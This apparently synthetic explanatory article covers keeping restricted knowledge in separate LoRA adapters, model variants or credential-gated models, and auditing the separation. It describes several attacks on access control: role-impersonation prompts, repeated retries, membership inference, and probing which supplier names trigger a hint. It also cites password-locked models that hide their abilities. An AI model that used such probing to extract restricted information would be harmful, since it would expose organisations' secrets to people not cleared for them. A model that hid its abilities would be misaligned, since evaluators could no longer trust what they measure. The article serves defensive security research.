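# Separate adapters and model variants for keeping sensitive knowledge within security compartments

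## Why a model trained on restricted data breaks file permissions

Organisations that hold sensitive information often divide it into compartments and give each member of staff access to only some of them. Training one language model on several compartments undoes this division, because the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) produce the answers for every user. Separate adapters or separate model variants can restore the division. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a shared model, and a model variant is a full copy of a model with its own weights.

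Compartments are based on need-to-know, the principle that people get access to a secret only if their work requires it, however trustworthy they are. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gives an example in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). An analyst who covers Iraq has no need to read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. If that analyst is given an assistant trained on everything the agency holds, Raymond argues, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Raymond now runs Unstructured, a company that sells a rival approach, but his argument holds regardless of that commercial interest.

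### What an access list protects

On an ordinary computer system, each restricted file has an access-control list naming the users or groups who may open it. When a program tries to open the file, the operating system checks the list against the identity of the user running the program, then allows or denies access. This works because the list applies to one identifiable file and the check happens before the program can read any of the contents.

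Training removes the edges. Developers first train a model on a very large general corpus. The base model, in the sense used here, is the shared model that results when all of that data is open to every user. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a narrower collection, such as a company's internal documents. In the notation of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, full fine-tuning starts from the base weights $\Phi_0$ and moves to $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$ in search of

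$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the text that should follow it, and $y_t$ is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in that text. Put plainly, the procedure adjusts the weights until the model gives high probability to the texts in the collection. The outer sum runs over every record. If the records come from ten compartments, $\Delta\Phi$ is one accumulated change with contributions from all ten, and no entry in it belongs to one file. An access list has nothing left to attach to. The original folders stay as well guarded as before, while anyone who can question the model can ask about what was in them.

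How much of its training data a model can reproduce varies a lot. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on about 4,000 short factual question-and-answer pairs. After five passes over the data, the model gave the exact answer to 91% of the questions it had trained on and 23% of similar questions it had not seen. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 68% and 20%. With full fine-tuning, the models learned far less of some other datasets, so a security officer cannot assume either that a particular secret is in the weights or that it is absent.

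Governments face the same problem. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* cites an MIT Technology Review report that the Pentagon plans to train copies of commercial models on classified data inside a secure data centre. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, worried mainly that one shared model could give classified material to department staff who lack clearance for it. He was less worried about the public, who would never have access to such a model.

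The right answer often depends on who asks, so refusing more questions would not fix this. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital where a cardiologist and a member of the finance office ask the same legitimate question, in identical words, about the average cost of a cardiac visit. The cardiologist is allowed to see patient records and should get an answer based on what patients paid. The finance office is allowed to see payroll and supply spending, so its answer should be the cost to the hospital.

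### A laboratory with ten compartments

AI companies have secrets of this kind about their own methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, examines the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. The study's central principle is compartmentalisation, which becomes stricter at each level from the second of its five security levels to the fifth. Know-how is harder to contain than model weights, which can be kept on a few guarded servers, because it is spread across code, chat messages, documents and people's memories, and a few lines of code or a brief conversation can be enough to pass it on. A single good answer from a model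 trained on such material may therefore contain the whole secret, so limits on how much a user can download would hardly help.

Some laboratories already work this way. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a practice called "information tenting", under which OpenAI staff could discuss the o1 model during its development only with colleagues who also had access to the project. One person described the drawback to the Financial Times: "You either had everything or nothing" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). The same person added that access became more selective over time.

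A compartment is a body of data whose records all require the same access rights. Jayaraman and colleagues call this a "security domain" and give the example of a set of files with the same group on their access lists. An imaginary laboratory has ten compartments: data recipes (which texts go into training, and in what proportions), reinforcement learning methods, chip plans, model architectures, unreleased test results, known weaknesses in safeguards, serving software, customer contracts, security incidents and release dates.

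A clearance is the set of compartments a user may draw on. One researcher in the laboratory has clearance for data recipes and reinforcement learning methods. An AI research agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and run experiments with little supervision, has clearance for those two compartments and for chip plans, because it has to schedule training runs on hardware the laboratory has not yet bought.

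Gateway software sits between the users and the model. It authenticates each user, looks up their clearance and decides which weights or settings will produce the answer. In Jayaraman and colleagues' formal account, the gateway attaches the list of permitted compartments to each question, and the user can neither see nor edit that list. The whole scheme depends on this assumption. Someone who steals the agent's login gets access to the agent's three compartments, however well the model keeps them apart.

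The researcher has query access, so they can send prompts and read answers but cannot read or change the weights. A thief who copies the model's files and an engineer who administers the servers both have weight access, so they can inspect the model, retrain it or run it without a gateway. A defence that works against one kind of access can be useless against the other.

Each document in the laboratory has a label listing the compartments it draws on, and a reader needs clearance for all of them to open it. Suppose a memo on training data for reinforcement learning has the label {data recipes, reinforcement learning methods}, and a hardware budget has the label {reinforcement learning methods, chip plans}. The join of the two labels contains every compartment that appears in either, which here is all three. Their meet contains only the compartment they share, reinforcement learning methods.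 If the agent reads both documents and writes a summary, the cautious label for the summary is the join, so the researcher who asked for it may not be cleared to read it. Researchers in military computer security worked out these rules decades ago, in the Bell–LaPadula model and later ideas such as non-interference.

### Why instructions to the model are not enough

The easiest remedy is to write the rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message. The laboratory could train one model on all ten compartments and tell it, for each user, which subjects to refuse. But the weights would still contain the chip plans, and the only protection would be instructions that the model might not follow.

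Jayaraman and colleagues tested a prompt-based baseline and found it ineffective. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five public datasets, each split into three to ten artificial compartments. They put a short tag such as "use domain 1" before every training text and used the same tags before the test prompts. If the tags had worked, the model would have behaved as if it had been trained only on the tagged compartment.

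The researchers checked this with membership inference, a method for guessing from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. Their score is the probability that the test ranks a record from the tagged compartment above one from another compartment, so 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The tagged models averaged between 0.50 and 0.59, and the quality of their answers changed little when the tag was wrong. Models with a separate adapter for each compartment averaged 0.93 or more on four of the five datasets.

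A model that ignored the tags would score 0.5 on average. Some compartments contain easier text than others, so their records look more familiar to the model whichever tag it receives. If compartment A beats compartment B 90% of the time under A's tag, then B beats A only 10% of the time under B's tag, and the average is 0.5. This would also explain the wide spread in one of the datasets, where one version of the test averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.43. The paper attributes the failure to tags that differed by only a token or two, too little for the model to pick up in training.

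That is a weak form of prompt control because a tag doesn't tell the model to refuse, and the paper acknowledges that other prompts might do better. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to what an operator would write. They put access rules for five company departments into the system prompt of three models with seven or eight billion weights, then attacked the models with prompts in which the user pretended to hold a different role. The attacks succeeded about 90% of the time without the rules, compared with 28% on two of the models and 31% on the third with the rules.

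The rules helped, but a user with query access can try again. If each attempt had an independent 28% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 80% of the time. The tested models were small, and current frontier models probably follow such rules more faithfully. The models also ran with their original weights, so the experiment measured whether answers stayed within a role. A model fine-tuned on the departments' secrets could have revealed more.

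How much a residual leak matters depends on the data. A company that mainly wants to stop staff from accidentally seeing one another's sales figures might reasonably accept a system prompt that works most of the time. Jayaraman and colleagues reject that standard for security. In their view, an organisation either has access control or does not, and a probabilistic defence does not count. That seems right for chip plans or the names of covert sources. A system prompt also offers no protection against someone who steals the model's weights, since they can run the model without it.

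### Four places to put the secret

The serious proposals differ in where the restricted knowledge sits and in what has to go wrong before it gets out.

1. The laboratory trains a separate adapter on each compartment, and the gateway attaches only the adapters that the user's clearance covers, as in the designs of Fleshman and colleagues and Jayaraman and colleagues.
2. It trains a credential-gated model, one set of weights that shows restricted knowledge only when a key, password or permission setting comes with the question.
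3. It trains a separate model variant for each compartment or class of user and runs each variant on a network of its own.
4. It keeps the secrets out of the weights and has the system fetch documents at the moment of the question, from a library limited to what the user may read, which is the method that German describes at the companies supplying American defence and intelligence agencies.

### The low-rank adapter

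Separate adapters became practical with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues developed at Microsoft. A language model consists largely of matrices that multiply vectors. Take one matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It turns an input $x$ of 4,096 numbers into an output $Wx$ of the same length, and full fine-tuning may change any of its 16,777,216 entries. LoRA freezes $W$ and learns a separate update, the product of two thin matrices:

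$$y = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B(Ax), \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{4096 \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times 4096}.$$

Here $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the strength of the update. With $r = 16$, the matrix $A$ compresses the 4,096 input numbers into 16, and $B$ expands those 16 back into 4,096, so the update can change the output in at most 16 independent directions. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ starts at zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. Training changes only $A$ and $B$.

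For a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the number of trained weights falls from $d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$ to $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026). In the example, that is $16 \times 8{,}192 = 131{,}072$ new weights, or 0.78% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. A model with 32 layers and four such matrices per layer would gain 16.8 million weights in total, as many as one full matrix contains.

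Hu and colleagues conjectured that such a small update can be enough because the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank". They adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4, which produced an adapter file of about 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model's 175 billion weights. Their tests on GPT-3 included summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries, which are closer to skills than to bodies of fact. A compartment's adapter has to teach the model facts, and the access-control experiments use higher ranks, with 64 in Jayaraman and colleagues and 32 or 64 in Fleshman and colleagues.

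Freezing $W$ matters more to a security officer than the adapter's size. Training on the compartment's data never changes the base model, so everything learned from that data is in $A$ and $B$. An operator can add the scaled product $BA$ to $W$ in advance, so that answers take no longer than before, and can later subtract it to recover $W$ and add another compartment's update. Between uses, the adapter is an ordinary file on a disk, so an access list can restrict who can read it.

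## One adapter for each compartment, chosen by the user's access rights

An adapter file can leak only information that training put into it. If the laboratory trains one adapter on its chip plans and keeps those plans out of every other file, a model running without that adapter does not contain them. Clever or repeated prompts can get around an instruction to keep the plans secret, but they cannot extract information that was never trained into the weights.

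What remains is deciding which files to load for each user. This is ordinary access control at the gateway, which security staff already know how to run and audit. The protection doesn't depend on how the model responds to prompts, so it doesn't weaken as attackers find better ones. An auditor could check much of it from the training logs, which record the folders used to train each adapter. This is a strong argument, but the main difficulty is establishing that the weights were never trained on the secret information.

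### Non-interference and the modular experts of 2023

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, turned the argument into a definition. They borrowed non-interference, a condition from the computer security of the early 1980s, under which nothing a user sees may depend on data above that user's clearance. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two versions of the laboratory's training data that agree on every compartment in the clearance $a$ and may differ anywhere else. A system satisfies non-interference for $a$ if

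$$P_{D}(\text{output} \mid a, x) = P_{D'}(\text{output} \mid a, x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x,$$

where $P_D$ is the probability distribution over answers after training on $D$. In the laboratory, imagine swapping every chip plan for a page of recipes and training everything again. A researcher without clearance for chip plans should get exactly the same distribution of answers as before. If single answers pass this test then whole conversations do too, because each new question can only build on earlier answers that carry no trace of the swap.

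Tiwari and colleagues contrast this with differential privacy, a family of methods that add noise so that no single record has much effect on a model. Differential privacy still leaks a little information, and it limits what all users can learn from the protected data, even those with clearance for it.

Their design gives each compartment an expert, a small set of weights trained on that compartment alone, and adds a gate that picks experts for each question. The gate was the hard part because the usual kind leaks information. Mixture-of-experts models, which also divide their weights into experts, normally learn the gate from all the training data. Even if such a gate activates only permitted experts, its choice among them depends on what it learned from forbidden compartments. For example, if a gate has learned from the chip plans that a certain codename relates to hardware, it may send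 a question containing the codename to a different permitted expert, which changes the answer.

So they built gates that use only permitted information. One gate uses BERT, an older model for representing text, to turn the start of the user's text into a vector. It compares this vector with an average vector for each permitted compartment, adds a bonus for compartments with more training data, and activates the three highest-scoring experts. The system then averages their predictions, giving more weight to experts that predicted the preceding text well.

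The experiments used GPT-2 on comments from 50 Reddit forums and OPT, another early language model, on 79 code repositories, with each forum or repository as a compartment. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text. A perplexity of 30 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 30 equally likely tokens each time. With one forum open to the user, perplexity on new comments was on average 11.5% lower than for GPT-2 without any experts. With all 50 open, it was about 38% lower, compared with 48% for a model fine-tuned on everything with no protection. On code, the reductions were 44% to 62%, compared with roughly 75% for the unprotected model. Isolation therefore reduced quality somewhat but kept most of the benefit of the restricted data. The experts could also be small, since full copies of the model beat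 adapters by at most 0.1% on the five largest forums.

Another of their gates, meant for very large numbers of compartments, seems to break the paper's own rule. It groups similar compartments into clusters and searches only the cluster nearest to the question. Tiwari and colleagues recompute each cluster's centre from permitted compartments, but they form the clusters using the vectors of all compartments. Swapping the chip plans for recipes might therefore move a permitted compartment to a different cluster, and a different expert would then answer. A user would learn very little from this, but forbidden data would still influence the choice of expert, which the paper's design was meant to prevent.

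### AdapterSwap, from folders to answers

Fleshman and colleagues built AdapterSwap with low-rank adapters as the experts. They first split the data by access rights, and can split a large compartment again to keep each training run short. In place of restricted data, they used about 1.06 million public web pages from 21 sites, including booking.com, Wired and the PLOS journals. Each site was a compartment, with between about 10,600 and 85,600 pages.

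They then trained a rank-64 adapter on each site for ten passes over its pages, leaving the base model frozen. They repeated the process with four base models of about seven billion weights each.

To choose among the adapters, they fitted a retriever, a separate program that predicts which compartment a question belongs to. They set aside sample pages from every site and used a small embedding model to turn each page into 768 numbers. They reduced these to fewer numbers with linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which labelled groups differ most. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which represented the results as overlapping bell-shaped clouds, one for each adapter.

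The retriever places each question in the same space and ranks the adapters by the density of their clouds at that point. The system then removes the adapters the user isn't cleared to use and attaches the highest-ranked one that remains. In the hospital example, the cardiologist and the finance officer get the same ranking, but the filter removes different adapters, so their answers differ. The system can also attach two or three adapters at once, though a single one worked best in these tests.

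In the main test, the researchers gave each model the first half of a page from one adapter's training data and measured the model's perplexity on the second half.

| Base model | Retriever picks the right adapter | Perplexity with the right adapter | Perplexity with the retriever's choice | Perplexity with the right adapter off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 77% | 2.9 | 4.2 | 16.1 |
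| Gemma-7B | 69% | 1.7 | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 81% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 28.2 |

These results are from 2024, and the models were small even then, so a laboratory today shouldn't expect the same retrieval accuracy or perplexities. The isolation carries over because it depends on which file the gateway loads, not on how capable the model is.

The retriever selected the wrong adapter for 19% to 31% of the pages. These errors reduce output quality. With Llama 2, for example, perplexity rose from 1.8 with the right adapter to 2.4 with the retriever's selection. The errors do not expose restricted knowledge, because the filter removes forbidden adapters regardless of the retriever's selection.

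The last column is harder to interpret. When the right adapter was off limits, the system attached the next best one, and an adapter trained on the wrong site can make a model perform worse than it would with no adapter. Gemma's 68.0 looks like an example. The test didn't include the base model alone, so it can't separate the effect of losing the secret from the damage done by an irrelevant adapter. The pages also came from the public web, the source of much of the base models' training data, so some of the models may already have been trained on them.

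Tiwari and colleagues ran a similar test and got a very different result. When they blocked access to the forum a text came from but left many others open, the improvement over plain GPT-2 shrank by only about 8%. They tested on comments that no expert had seen, which measured how well the experts had learned to write like Reddit, and they could learn much of that from other forums. Fleshman and colleagues, by contrast, tested on pages from the training data, which measured what an adapter had memorised. Memorisation matters more for secrets, but the Reddit result is a warning that a model can do well on restricted material it has never seen if enough of the permitted material resembles it.

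Separate adapters also keep training on one compartment from degrading what the model learned from another. Fleshman and colleagues trained Falcon on a year of news articles, one month at a time. When they kept fine-tuning the same weights, the model soon got worse at the first month's articles. With a separate adapter for each month, it didn't, because later training didn't change the first adapter. Separate adapters also let an operator remove a document by retraining only the adapter that was trained on it.

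### Auditing the separation

Non-interference is hard to check directly, because it compares a system with another that nobody has built. Jayaraman and colleagues, in their work on what they call Permissioned LLMs, started from a condition that an engineer can verify. During training, their system draws each batch of records from one compartment and sends it to that compartment's adapter. A compartment $s$ "affects" the weights $W_s$ that its data changed. For a user with clearance $S_u$, an answer is a relevant response if the model produced it with

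$$W_{S_u} = \bigcup_{s \in S_u} W_s$$

and whatever weights belong to no compartment, which in practice means the base model. The system enforces access control correctly if every answer to every user is relevant in this sense.

Separate adapters provably satisfy this. Each adapter was trained on one compartment, and the gateway activates only the adapters in $S_u$, so only permitted compartments affect the weights in use. The proof assumes that the gateway's list of clearances is accurate and safe from tampering.

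Software can have bugs, so Jayaraman and colleagues also define an audit. In the laboratory, the auditor would log in as someone cleared for chip plans and ask a question drawn from those plans, then ask the same question as someone cleared only for customer contracts. A scoring method rates from 0 to 1 how strongly each answer reflects the chip plans, and the system passes if the two scores differ by at least a threshold $\alpha$. The two accounts must have no compartment in common, or the gap will shrink even when the system is working correctly. The auditor repeats this for other pairs of accounts.

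They propose two ways of scoring. The Utility Gap Index compares the quality of the answers:

$$\text{UGI} = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\,\bigl|\,U(q \mid i) - U(q \mid j)\,\bigr|, \qquad q \text{ drawn from compartment } i,$$

where $U(q \mid i)$ is, for instance, the share of questions that the model answers word for word when compartment $i$'s adapter is active. The Domain Distinguishability Index is the score from their experiment with prompt tags: how well membership inference separates records of compartment $i$ from records of compartment $j$, here with compartment $i$'s adapter active.

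They tried both on the same five datasets with one active adapter at a time. The largest utility gap, about 0.50 for word-for-word accuracy, was on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that they divided into ten subjects such as art, sport and video games. They take a gap above 0.2 on this measure as sufficient evidence that access control is working. The Domain Distinguishability Index was close to 1 in almost all cases.

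PubMedQA, a collection of about 200,000 questions on medical articles, was the exception. It has no natural compartments, so the researchers made ten by grouping similar articles. The utility gap was close to zero, meaning that answers were about equally good whichever adapter was active. Membership inference results varied with the attack. The simplest attack, which uses only the probability the model assigns to a text, scored 0.81 on Llama-3.1-8B. When the auditor allowed 1% false alarms, it identified only 16% of the records that the adapter had trained on. The strongest attack compares that probability with the one from a reference model, which corrects for texts that any model would assign a high probability. It scored 1.00 and identified 98%.

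The researchers trained the adapters in the same way for all of these tests, so the adapters were equally separate and only the metrics' ability to detect the separation changed. A real laboratory's data recipes and reinforcement learning methods probably resemble each other more than questions on art resemble questions on sport. A utility gap near zero could then mean that the gateway is failing to enforce clearances, or merely that the compartments are alike. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore prefer the membership test, though they concede that it is only as good as the best attack available.

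The utility gap also fails to detect swapped adapters. Its formula takes the absolute value of the difference, so a gateway that gave the chip-plans adapter to the contracts staff and the contracts adapter to the chip designers would get the same score as one that assigned them correctly. An auditor should therefore check the sign of the difference as well. The membership test would catch the mistake, because its score would fall towards zero.

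### What the choice of adapter reveals

Lazier, Dhar and colleagues (2025), in *AC-LoRA*, built a complete corporate chatbot on the same principle. Alongside each adapter, the system stores embeddings of the documents that trained it, which are vectors arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It turns the user's question into a vector $q$ and compares it with the vector $d$ of each permitted document by cosine similarity,

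$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The system loads the permitted adapters whose documents come closest. If it loads more than one, the same similarity scores decide how much each adapter contributes to the answer. Nobody has to train a gate, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the method "(almost) training-free", although the adapters themselves still need training. Lazier and colleagues report that on two datasets AC-LoRA matched or exceeded the best existing methods for mixing adapters. They also applied the design to image generation.

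The stored embeddings come from the secret documents, so they need the same protection as the documents. A similarity search over permitted documents would return the same results if the forbidden compartment held recipes instead of chip plans, because the search uses nothing from that compartment.

AC-LoRA has another feature that doesn't pass. According to the documentation for Huawei's *AC-LORA* code, when the most relevant adapter lies outside the user's permissions, the system shows a hint that the best information may not be accessible to them. To do this, it has to compare the question with material that the user may not see. Suppose a researcher without clearance asks whether the laboratory is buying chips from a particular supplier. The hint appears when the forbidden compartment holds the real chip plans, but not when recipes replace them. The hint therefore reveals something about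 the compartment's contents, even though no forbidden adapter loads.

One hint reveals at most one yes-or-no answer, but users can ask many questions. In principle, twenty such answers can identify one possibility among a million. Similarity scores are far too imprecise to be that efficient, but a researcher could still go through a list of fifteen suppliers and note which names trigger the hint.

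Whether these hints are a problem depends on the organisation. In most companies everybody knows that payroll records exist, and a hint that tells people whom to ask is useful. Even there, an employee could ask about redundancies at one office after another and use the hints to guess where they might be planned. An organisation with secret projects should turn the hints off, or replace them with a fixed list of the compartments that a user may apply to join. The list would be the same whatever the question, so it would reveal nothing about the documents.

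AdapterSwap has a milder version of the same problem, because Fleshman and colleagues fitted its retriever on samples from every compartment. Linear discriminant analysis finds directions that separate all the groups at once, so a change to the chip plans shifts the directions for everyone. Some questions near a boundary will then go to a different permitted adapter. AdapterSwap therefore satisfies Jayaraman and colleagues' definition, since only permitted adapters shape the answer, but fails Tiwari and colleagues' stricter one. Someone with query access would learn very little. A researcher with two adapters could learn at most one bit from each choice, and can't see which adapter was chosen. Someone who stole a copy of the retriever would learn more, including a rough statistical outline of every compartment's subject matter.

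The shared fit made the retriever much more accurate. When Fleshman and colleagues replaced linear discriminant analysis with principal component analysis, which ignores the compartment labels, the retriever picked the right adapter only 45% to 53% of the time. Principal component analysis also doesn't remove the leak if it still uses samples from all compartments.

Later work has moved away from shared retrievers. *SEQR* (2025) rules out training a router on data from several protected compartments where security is strict, because known attacks can recover information about training data. Its low-rank adapters all share one matrix $A$, which keeps its random starting values, and each compartment trains only its own matrix $B_i$. For an input $x$, the system picks the adapter whose output $B_iAx$ has the largest norm. If it computes this only for permitted adapters, data from forbidden compartments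 does not affect the choice. *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) also selects adapters without further training or access to the data.

A laboratory that prefers the AdapterSwap retriever could fit a separate one for each clearance, using samples only from the compartments that clearance covers. Fitting takes little compute, and a laboratory with ten compartments probably has a few dozen distinct clearances in use, far fewer than the 1,024 possible. When a user has access to several compartments, the system also has to combine their adapters. *AC-LoRA* does this by weighting the adapters' outputs, while *PermDoRA* (2026) merges the adapters themselves under a role-based policy.

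### How a secret can still get through

The proof by Jayaraman and colleagues holds by construction because it follows from which weights the system used. It applies to folders, and a secret can be in more than one folder.

Suppose an engineer who works on serving software pastes three lines of the chip plans into a design note so that colleagues know how much memory to expect. The note goes into the serving-software compartment, whose adapter trains on it. Anyone cleared for serving software can now ask about memory on the new chips and get a correct answer. Every response is still formally relevant, and non-interference still holds, because both definitions treat the note as permitted data. The same thing happens if someone saves a whole document in the wrong folder. Algorithmic secrets are especially vulnerable to such leaks because they are short and widely scattered.

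The audit metrics would probably miss it. Imagine that 1% of the chip plans have ended up in the serving-software compartment and that membership inference otherwise works perfectly. With the serving-software adapter active, 99% of the chip plans look unfamiliar, and the test ranks them correctly. The other 1% look just like training records, and the test can only guess. The score is

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.995,$$

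which any auditor would accept. A high score shows that two adapters differ, as they should, but two adapters can differ greatly and still share the one paragraph that matters.

Secrets can also leak through the base model. Both definitions exempt it on the assumption that it contains nothing secret. Huawei's documentation requires that the base model be trained only on publicly accessible data and that the adapters' sensitive datasets not overlap. The first condition may be harder for an AI laboratory to meet than for a bank. A bank can use a base model from a supplier that never had the bank's files, but a laboratory trains its own and may be tempted to include its employees' code, documents and conversations with AI assistants. Once a secret is in the base model, every user is exposed to it whichever adapter they use, and no gateway setting can remove it.

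Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't support deep hierarchies of compartments with arbitrary overlaps, which are common in real organisations. For example, the memo on training data for reinforcement learning is labelled with two compartments. It can't be used to train either compartment's adapter, because each adapter also serves people who are cleared for only one of the two. The memo needs a third adapter, or it has to stay out of training.

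An auditor could test more directly whether the chip plans influence anyone else's answers by deleting the chip-plans adapter and its samples, refitting the retriever, and asking the system a few thousand questions as users without that clearance. If the system runs with fixed numerical settings, every probability should be exactly the same as before. This test would expose a shared retriever or a hint, which the other metrics don't detect. It wouldn't find the pasted lines in the design note, so the laboratory could also plant a few invented facts in the chip plans, such as a made-up part number, wait some months, and then ask for them through every other adapter.

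## One model that unlocks knowledge for holders of a credential

To build a credential-gated model, the laboratory trains one set of weights on all ten compartments, and the user's key, password or permission setting determines how much of that knowledge the model reveals. Documents that belong to two compartments, such as the laboratory's memo on training data for reinforcement learning, therefore need no extra adapter.

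One shared model is also more efficient to run. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that servers work most efficiently when all requests use the same weights and can be processed in one batch. Separate variants and adapters break up the batches. The number of variants can also grow very fast. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) calculates that a provider using separate models to lock any combination of $N$ abilities needs $2^N - 1$ models, or 1,023 for ten compartments. A laboratory with a few dozen clearances in use would need far fewer, but it would still have to train, test and maintain each one.

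A single model can also learn how the chip plans relate to the training runs the chips are for, which an adapter trained only on the chip plans cannot. Filtering the answers of an ordinary shared model would keep that benefit, but in *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) expect it to block too much. A model that doesn't take permissions into account mixes public and restricted knowledge in the same answer, so the filter would reject responses to questions that public knowledge alone could answer. If the model does take the user's permissions into account, it can leave the restricted part out.

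All these advantages depend on storing the secrets in weights that every request uses. Depending on the design, the credential acts on the prompt, the model's internal activations, or the weights.

### A key in the prompt

The earliest of these locks came from research on models that hide what they can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. The default password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", appeared before and after the problem. In 80% of the locked examples, the researchers inserted a wrong password so that the model had to learn the exact one. They wanted to know whether evaluators could bring out the hidden ability, and found that a small amount of further training was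 enough.

Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to control access to knowledge. Their key is a string of ten random tokens in the system prompt. Each restricted question $x$ in the training data comes with two replies, a detailed answer and a refusal. When the key $\lambda$ is present, the detailed answer is the preferred reply $y_w$ and the refusal is the rejected reply $y_l$. Without the key, the two trade places. The researchers then use direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on such pairs by minimising

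$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[G(y_w) - G(y_l)]\bigr), \qquad \text{where } G(y) = \log f_\theta(y \mid \lambda, x) - \log f_{\text{ref}}(y \mid \lambda, x).$$

$f_\theta$ is the model in training, and $f_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy frozen before training. The gain $G(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made the reply $y$. The loss falls as the preferred reply's gain rises relative to the rejected reply's. $\sigma$ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. A second loss of the same form, computed without the key, trains the model to keep answering public questions.

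In one of two tests, Liu and colleagues locked a whole subject, medicine, using about 7,300 exchanges between patients and doctors. The other test is closer to the laboratory's problem. It used a dataset made for research on approximate unlearning (further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge), with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. They first taught the models about all 200 authors and then locked the knowledge about 20 of them. With the key, Llama-3-8B recalled the locked authors almost as well as before, scoring 0.976 for overlap with the correct answers, down from 0.983.

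The paper reports F1 scores of 97 to 99 out of 100 for access control on the invented authors, but these scores make the lock look stronger than it was. F1 combines precision (the share of detailed answers that the model was right to give) and recall (the share of permitted questions that it answered). The model should have answered in 4,000 of the 4,400 test cases, so those cases dominate the score. The published precision and recall imply that, with no key present, Llama-3-8B gave detailed answers to about 43 of the 400 locked questions (11%), Llama-2-7B to about 69 (17%) and Llama-2-13B to about 5. Some of those answers may have been wrong, so the real leak could be smaller. On medical questions the same calculation gives less than 1% for all three models, probably because recognising a medical question is easier than remembering which 20 of 200 names to protect.

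Liu and colleagues also tried random wrong keys, ten at each of three lengths, and report that the models refused every locked question. This is hard to reconcile with the leaks above, unless the models respond differently to a wrong key than to no key. A much more likely problem than someone guessing the key is a colleague passing it on, since all authorised users share one key that unlocks everything. Guessing is difficult because Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{45}$ keys of ten tokens. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the key is fixed and that the scheme has only two levels of access.

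*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the secret key with permission labels. The gateway writes the user's labels into the system prompt. Before it answers, the model must write a short check that states which permission the question requires, which permissions the user holds, and whether those are sufficient. The training examples include users with the right labels, the wrong labels and no labels. This suits the two-compartment memo, because the model can learn that a question about it requires both labels. The model's answer depends on the written check. When the researchers forced a contradiction into any one of its steps, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%.

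Tests of the design used three small models and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. None of eight kinds of adversarial prompt succeeded more than 0.27% of the time for users who held the wrong label. Users with no label succeeded up to 9% of the time against the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. The check reduced accuracy for authorised users on some tasks. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.8% for them on WMDP, almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, an exam divided into 57 subjects with a label each, it scored 62.9%, compared with 69.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

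The paper's comparisons with rival designs need some care. It reports that SudoLM answered 79% to 100% of WMDP questions from users with the wrong label, even without an attack, but the version tested used permission labels in place of the random key. The paper also counts separate adapters as leaky, because a model with the wrong adapter still answered many questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B scored 48% on WMDP before any fine-tuning, so much of that leak was public knowledge already in the base model. The chip plans would not leak this way if they were absent from the base model's training data.

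In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned models to answer according to the user's role, and compared them with classifiers that judge each request.

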